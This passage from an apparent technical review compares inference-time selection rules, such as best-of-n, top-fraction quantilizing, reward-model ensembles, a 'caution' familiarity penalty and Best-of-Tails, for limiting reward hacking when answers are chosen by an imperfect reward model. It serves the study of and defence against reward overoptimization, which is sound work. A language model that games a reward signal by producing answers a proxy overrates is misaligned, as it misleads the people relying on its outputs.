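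Setting the derivative to zero gives M = √(0.5/0.04875) = 3.2, where the expected true reward is 0.688. The chi-squared rule reaches at most 0.648. At M = 3.2, choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction returns a worthless answer 16% of the time, compared with 19% for best-of-4, and never returns an answer from below the 69th percentile.

A finite pool gives most of this benefit. With M = 3, the results are:

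| n | Best-of-n | Random pick from the top third |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 6 | 0.599 | 0.641 |
| 30 | 0.197 | 0.676 |
| 300 | 0.000 | 0.686 |
| no limit on n | 0 | 0.687 |

The top-fraction rule does best here because, with enough samples and a tuned M, it is at least as good as any rule that selects by quantile and never favors a lower quantile over a higher one. This holds for every calibration curve. Such rules include best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson, the tilted distribution and the chi-squared rule, as long as they use quantile scores. The density of any such rule is a mixture of uniform distributions over top fractions of different sizes. Its expected true reward is then an average of what those fractions achieve, so it cannot exceed that of the best one.

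Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction has the largest advantage when the curve drops sharply near u = 1, because the other rules give the most weight to the answers there. If the curve rises all the way to u = 1, every rule approaches the same maximum as selection becomes sharper, and best-of-n usually gets close to it with fewer samples.

### Choosing M

Sriraman and Block say that M still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-n to remain dominant wherever a fall in true reward at large n is not a concern. The bound suggests choosing M to balance M·ε_pw against E_M, but developers rarely know either. If developers have labelled answers, they can tune M as they would n, by comparing the average true reward of the top-scoring 1/M of answers for several values of M.

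If M is badly chosen, true reward can still fall as n grows. With M = 20 in the five-percent example, the rule is the same as best-of-4 at n = 4 and has an expected true reward of 0.619. As n grows, it approaches choosing at random from the top 5%, where every answer is worthless. As with the chi-squared rule, only the regret bound is guaranteed not to worsen as n grows, although Sriraman and Block say their rule "provably eliminates reward-hacking".

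When the highest-scoring small share d of all answers is worthless and the rest are in the right order, the best fraction to pick from is about √(2d). This is 32% for d = 5% and 4.5% for d = 0.1%, so the fraction should be much larger than d. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a similar square root for an agent that sees false rewards in a share d of all states and picks at random among the states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. The threshold with the best regret bound is 1 − √d.

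### When another rule does better

A single M can be a poor choice when the gaps between scores carry information. Suppose that on half of the prompts, 1% of answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. On the other half, 90% of answers are correct and score 0.50, while the wrong ones score 0.51. The first kind of prompt needs very strong selection and the second needs almost none. Neither best-of-n nor any fixed fraction achieves an average accuracy above 50%. The tilted distribution with λ = 10 reaches 94% because it responds strongly to the large gap and hardly at all to the small one. The chi-squared rule with β = 0.01 reaches about 90%.

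Quantilizing also loses its advantage if the scores err in the other direction. Carey considers a proxy that can underrate an action without limit but overrate it only by a bounded amount. The best guarantee then comes from either always taking the highest-scoring action or imitating the base distribution. If errors are unbounded in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Imitation can also be best when errors go only one way. *When to use quantilization* explains that a smaller fraction raises both the average score and the possible hidden loss, so shrinking the fraction gains nothing if the scores barely differ.

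Sriraman and Block's paper contains proofs but no experiments. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball, by training agents to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the proxy reward scored highly on it but badly on the true reward, where the quantilizers beat it. Only the quantilizer that used the top 1% of Hopper demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. These results are only indirect evidence about language models, because training an imitator adds errors that selecting among finished answers avoids.

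## Penalizing uncertain or unusually high scores

Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction limits the damage from wrong scores but doesn't change the scores themselves. Other rules adjust the scores first, usually by lowering them where the reward model may be wrong. This applies the principle of pessimism to single answers. Best-of-Tails instead keeps the scores and uses their distribution to set how strongly to favor high-scoring answers.

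A rule that adjusts every score and then returns the top candidate is still best-of-n, only with a different proxy reward. It has its own calibration curve, and true reward can still peak and fall if that curve falls at the top. Suppose that a penalty in the five-percent example sends nine out of ten of the worthless top answers to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the order of all other answers unchanged. The remaining worthless answers then occupy the top 0.5%:

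| n | True reward without the penalty | True reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The penalty raises the peak true reward and moves the peak from n = 4 to n = 14, but true reward still collapses at large n. A large n is safe only if the penalty catches nearly all overrated answers.

### Disagreement between reward models

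One sign that a score may be wrong is that other reward models disagree with it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus γ times the variance of the scores, where γ sets the strength of the penalty

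Suppose four of five reward models give one answer a 1 and the fifth gives it a 0, while all five give another answer 0.75. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, at 0.8. Ranking by the minimum puts the second ahead, and so does the variance penalty with γ = 0.5, which reduces the first answer's score to 0.72.

In their main experiment, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and an ensemble of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. With clean training labels, true reward did not fall with any of the three rules. When they flipped 25% of the labels, it fell with the mean but not with the other two. At the largest n, the ensembles' true reward was higher than the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. A single reward model might have done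 better at a smaller n, so these figures may overstate the ensembles' advantage over a single model with a well-tuned n.

Taking the minimum requires tuning only the number of reward models, while the variance penalty also requires tuning γ. Neither method needs labelled answers at selection time, but tuning γ does require them. True reward was not observed to fall up to n = 12,500, but no theorem rules out a fall at larger n.

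Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. If each of five reward models overrated a random 5% of answers independently of the others, all five would overrate the same answer about once in 3.2 million answers. But if all five overrate the same 0.1% of answers, the minimum of their scores will be too high for those answers as well, and true reward can fall as it would with a single reward model.

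Ensemble members are likely to share mistakes because they usually have a common origin. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned all five of theirs from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affected the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that the same paper also found ensembles work better when the members come from separate pretraining runs.

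Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, and even running several finished models multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling* instead uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each ensemble member, and takes the minimum of the members' scores. This needs much less compute, but members that share nearly all of their parameters probably also share more of their mistakes.

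### Similarity to the other candidates

Another approach favors answers that resemble what the reference model usually writes. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the candidate with the highest value of

score + γ · (average similarity to the n candidates)

The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors from a text-embedding model. The rule is best-of-n when γ = 0. When γ is very large, the score has no effect and the rule returns the candidate most similar on average to the others, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

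The bonus can also be interpreted as a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If a rule always returns the same answer, the only option is to move all the probability of the other candidates to that answer. The Wasserstein distance is then the average dissimilarity between the answer and the candidates, so maximizing average similarity minimizes the Wasserstein distance to the sample.

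Jinnai and colleagues also tried the KL divergence, which amounts to favoring answers with a high probability under the reference model, but it rarely improved on best-of-n. Under the KL divergence, "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are entirely different answers, whereas their embeddings are close together.

They tested the similarity bonus on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with up to 128 candidates. The proxies correlated only weakly with the reward model used as the judge, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. Selecting with the bonus outperformed both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in a wide range of settings.

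This method needs labels only to tune γ, but it does not guarantee that true reward will not fall. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus cannot make up for an overrating of more than 2γ. If most candidates make the same mistake, the bonus favors it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the rule because comparing every pair of candidates takes time proportional to n². But cosine similarity doesn't require comparing every pair. Once all the answers' vectors are scaled to length 1, an answer's average similarity to the candidates is the dot product of its vector with the average of all the vectors. Scoring every candidate this way takes time proportional to n.

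### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block, who wrote *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unusual answers through the reward model's own internal features, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to a score. They train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce these features:

1. Sample answers from the reference model to a set of training prompts.
2. Pass each answer through the first layers of the reward model (ten in the main experiments) and record the resulting features T(y).
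3. Train the predictor P to minimize the squared error ‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

The predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of answer it has often seen and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. At selection time, its error serves as a penalty, and the rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

score − γ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Yu and colleagues call this "caution" because it reverses curiosity, a technique in which a learning agent gets a bonus for reaching states that its predictor gets wrong. Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. The penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

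In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers per problem and OASST, a weak reward model, scored them. The predictor saw only answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two tasks test whether the penalty transfers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Task | Score only | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
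|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution improved accuracy on all three tasks, both at the best n and at n = 512. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy with caution still fell after its peak, by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. They nevertheless describe the GSM8K accuracy as rising monotonically with n.

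The rule in the last column ignores the score and returns the most familiar answer, yet it surprisingly nearly matches the combined rule on GSM8K and beats it on the other two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers, not from correcting the reward model's scores. The score would presumably contribute more with a better reward model.

Part of the gain also comes from favoring answers in the required format. The prompts asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another, a correct answer with the marker rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most answers contain the correct number but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. A format check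 could have filtered them out without a predictor.

The strength of the penalty affects accuracy, and choosing it requires labelled answers. On a scale from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only), GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% at 0 to 81.0% at 0.8, and was 79.8% at 1. The choice of features also affects accuracy, which was only 74.9% at 0.8 when the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features.

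A more accurate predictor can make selection worse. The predictors that reproduced the features best had an average error of 0.127 and gave 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy at n = 512, while simpler predictors, with errors of 0.242 to 0.281, gave 81.3% to 82.2%. A very good predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

### What the theorem about caution proves

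Yu and colleagues prove that caution outperforms best-of-n in a simplified model where each answer is a vector of Gaussian random numbers. True reward is a weighted sum that depends on only some directions of this vector. The proxy reward matches true reward along those directions but also depends on irrelevant ones.

In the simplest case, the score is a + b, where the true reward a and the error b are independent standard normal variables. Half of the variance in scores then comes from the error, and at every n, best-of-n obtains on average 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best candidate's true reward. For n = 1,000, the best candidate has an average true reward of 3.24, and the answer best-of-n selects has an average of 2.29.

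Now suppose the penalty is exactly |b|. The adjusted score is a when b is positive and a − 2|b| when b is negative, so it never exceeds the true reward. About half of the candidates, roughly 500, have a positive b, so their adjusted scores equal their true rewards. The selected answer is therefore at least as good as the best of these, which has a true reward of about 3.0.

More generally, caution's shortfall from the best candidate stays below a constant as n grows, while best-of-n's shortfall grows like √(log n). But true reward never falls under best-of-n in this model, because all the errors are Gaussian with constant variance. The theorem therefore shows that true reward can rise faster under caution, but not whether caution prevents a fall.

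The theory also differs from the experiments in the predictor's training data. It assumes that the training answers vary only in the relevant directions while the candidates vary in all directions, whereas in the experiments both came from the reference model. If both came from the same model in the linear version of the theory, the predictor would learn every direction in which the candidates vary, and its error would fall to zero everywhere. In practice the method relies on a predictor too small or too briefly trained to learn the rarer patterns, which fits the finding that simpler predictors work better.

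### Whether regularizing the distribution is too conservative

Yu and colleagues regard InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it limits how far the whole distribution of selected answers can move from the reference model. This limit applies whether an unusual answer is overrated or better than the rest. Their own method penalizes each answer separately, so it can still select a high-scoring answer every time if that answer's features look familiar.

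The criticism is partly justified, because InferenceTimePessimism has to allow for the worst possible pattern of errors and did worse than best-of-n with some strong reward models. But caution also cannot distinguish an overrated answer from an excellent one. It penalizes unfamiliarity, so it may reject a correct solution that uses an unusual method or notation. On problems that the reference model usually gets wrong, the penalty favors familiar answers that are mostly wrong.

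In a comparison on GSM8K with the chi-squared rule, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, caution was the most effective at limiting the fall in true reward. Combining it with any of the other methods was about as stable as using it alone. This evidence for the criticism comes from one weak reward model, on the task used to train the predictor.

### Weighted pooling of several models

Ensembles and caution decide in advance which scores to distrust. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* instead learns this from labelled problems. The method adds up the scores of m models with weights ω₁ to ω_m, and returns candidate y with probability proportional to

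exp(ω₁s₁(y) + … + ω_m s_m(y) − s₁(y))

The term s is the usual score for a reward model and the logarithm of the answer's probability for a language model. The first model is the reference model, and the formula subtracts s₁ because the candidates already come from that model. Setting the weight ω₁ above 1 is another way to favor familiar answers, in this case those to which the reference model assigns high probability.

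The weights can be negative. If a reward model is wrong more often than chance, a negative weight turns its preference into evidence against an answer, while a weight of zero means the model is ignored. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino set the weights by gradient ascent on the average true reward that the rule would achieve on calibration problems with known answers. Both experiments used 200 calibration problems. Each problem supplies many labelled candidates, since a program can compare every candidate with the known answer.

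The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. LLaVA 1.5 7B answered 63.4% of the questions correctly by itself. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set to any level. Relying entirely on an inaccurate reward model would have reduced accuracy to that model's level. With calibrated weights, accuracy gradually returned to LLaVA's baseline as the reward model got worse. Once the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly that of random guessing, negative weights raised accuracy above the baseline.

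In the second experiment, four small language models scored up to 200 answers to GSM8K problems by the likelihood they assigned to each answer. Sampling with calibrated weights mostly outperformed best-of-n with any single judge or with the unweighted sum, and improved more steadily with n. Returning the candidate with the highest weighted sum did better still. The largest judge, Phi-3.5 Mini, had much of the influence. With answers from Gemma 3 1B, its weight was 33.9, while the next largest weight was 10.2. Phi-3.5 answered 81.5% of the problems correctly with a single attempt, more than the pool achieved with answers from Gemma 3 1B or Qwen2 1.5B. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidates, every method improved only slightly on its single-attempt accuracy.

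The weights replace a tuned n, and setting them requires labels. The returned answer's distribution provably approaches the weighted pool at a rate of 1/n, but this is the convergence result for soft best-of-n applied to a new score, so it guarantees nothing about true reward.

### Best-of-Tails

Labels are often unavailable, so it would be useful to judge from the scores alone how far to trust them. Hsu, Lei and Chen designed *Best-of-Tails* to do this. For each prompt, it uses the highest candidate scores to choose a rule somewhere between soft best-of-n, which they call optimistic, and linear weighting in the style of InferenceTimePessimism, which they call pessimistic.

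The method first scales the scores so that the highest possible score is 1. It then estimates how crowded the range just below 1 is. The model assumes that the share of answers within a distance g of the maximum is about g^(1/h). A large h means that many answers score close to the maximum, and Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail. (In the earlier discussion of reward model errors, a heavy tail meant that extreme errors were common.) They estimate h with a formula that the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975:

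h = (1/K) · Σ_{i=1}^{K} log[(1 − s₍K+1₎)/(1 − s₍i₎)]

Here s₍i₎ is the i-th highest score and K is about √n. With 16 candidates, K is 4. If the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, then h = 0.82. If they are 0.35, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, then h = 0.04.

The next step converts h into a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + h/(h + h₀)

where h₀ is the median of h over many prompts. With h₀ = 0.1, the two sets of scores above give α = 1.89 and α = 1.29. Each candidate then gets the weight

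(1 + (α−1)·s/β)^(1/(α−1))

and the rule picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(s/β), which is soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is 1 + s/β, which grows linearly with the score. The formula comes from penalizing the Tsallis divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence (α → 1) and, up to a constant factor, the chi-squared divergence (α = 2).

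At α = 2, however, these weights differ from those of InferenceTimePessimism, which subtracts a threshold c from every score and gives no weight to candidates below it. Hsu and colleagues leave out the threshold and divide the weights by their sum, which gives the correct solution only in the KL case. Without a threshold, an answer with a score of 1 can never have more than twice the weight of one with a score of 0.5, however small β is. This is equivalent to using InferenceTimePessimism with a β no smaller than the average score. In the five-percent example with quantile scores, that β is at least 0.5, so true reward is at most 0.57, compared with 0.65 at the best β.

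Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and AlpacaFarm with four reward models and n up to 1,024. They report that true reward often fell with best-of-n and soft best-of-n, and levelled off early with the pessimistic rule. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and avoided the fall. It beat all the others with Mistral 7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, but only matched best-of-n with Llama 3 3B and Llama-RM on MMLU. Judging from their formulas, the pessimistic rule in these tests may also have lacked the threshold, which could explain why its reward levelled off early.

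The rule sets α without labels, but β still needs tuning. The estimate of h is also noisy, with a standard error of about h/√K, which is 38% of h for n = 49 and 18% for n = 1,024.

### Whether the scores show when to be careful

The theory behind Best-of-Tails compares upper bounds on regret, so it cannot show that true reward never falls. It is meant to show that α should be near 2 when h is large and near 1 when h is small. But the bounds also depend on ε, the root mean squared error of the reward model, which h does not measure. When h is large and n is large enough to make sampling error negligible, the paper's formulas for the two extremes give linear weights a lower bound than exponential ones only if ε exceeds 0.63 at β = 1, or 0.018 at β = 0.1. With an ε of 0.1 and the same h, exponential weights would therefore have the lower bound at β = 1, and linear weights at β = 0.1.

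Hsu and colleagues base their general conclusion on another formula, which covers values of α between the extremes. That formula is an approximation around α = 2. At α = 1, it gives exponential weights no gain in proxy reward, while their formula for the extreme case gives a gain of 0.37/h at β = 1.

The more basic problem is that unlabelled scores show how many answers reach a given score, but not how many of those answers are correct. The reward model in the five-percent example can produce exactly the same distribution of scores as one that ranks every answer correctly. Both then have the same h, so Best-of-Tails treats them identically, although only the first needs caution.

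This fits the tests of capping n by Gui and colleagues, where the spread of the highest scores did worse than chance as a warning sign, with an AUC of 0.355. The 95% interval (0.13 to 0.59) includes the chance level of 0.5, so the data do not show that the opposite rule would work either. This tests Best-of-Tails only indirectly, because the spread is a different statistic from h. Gui and colleagues could not run the method itself, partly because the dataset does not specify the highest possible score.

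The missing maximum is also a practical problem, because many reward models have no fixed upper limit and the estimate depends heavily on the limit chosen. If the maximum in the first example above were 2 instead of 1, the scaled scores would halve and h would drop from 0.82 to 0.09, even though the reward model and the ranking of the answers would be the same.
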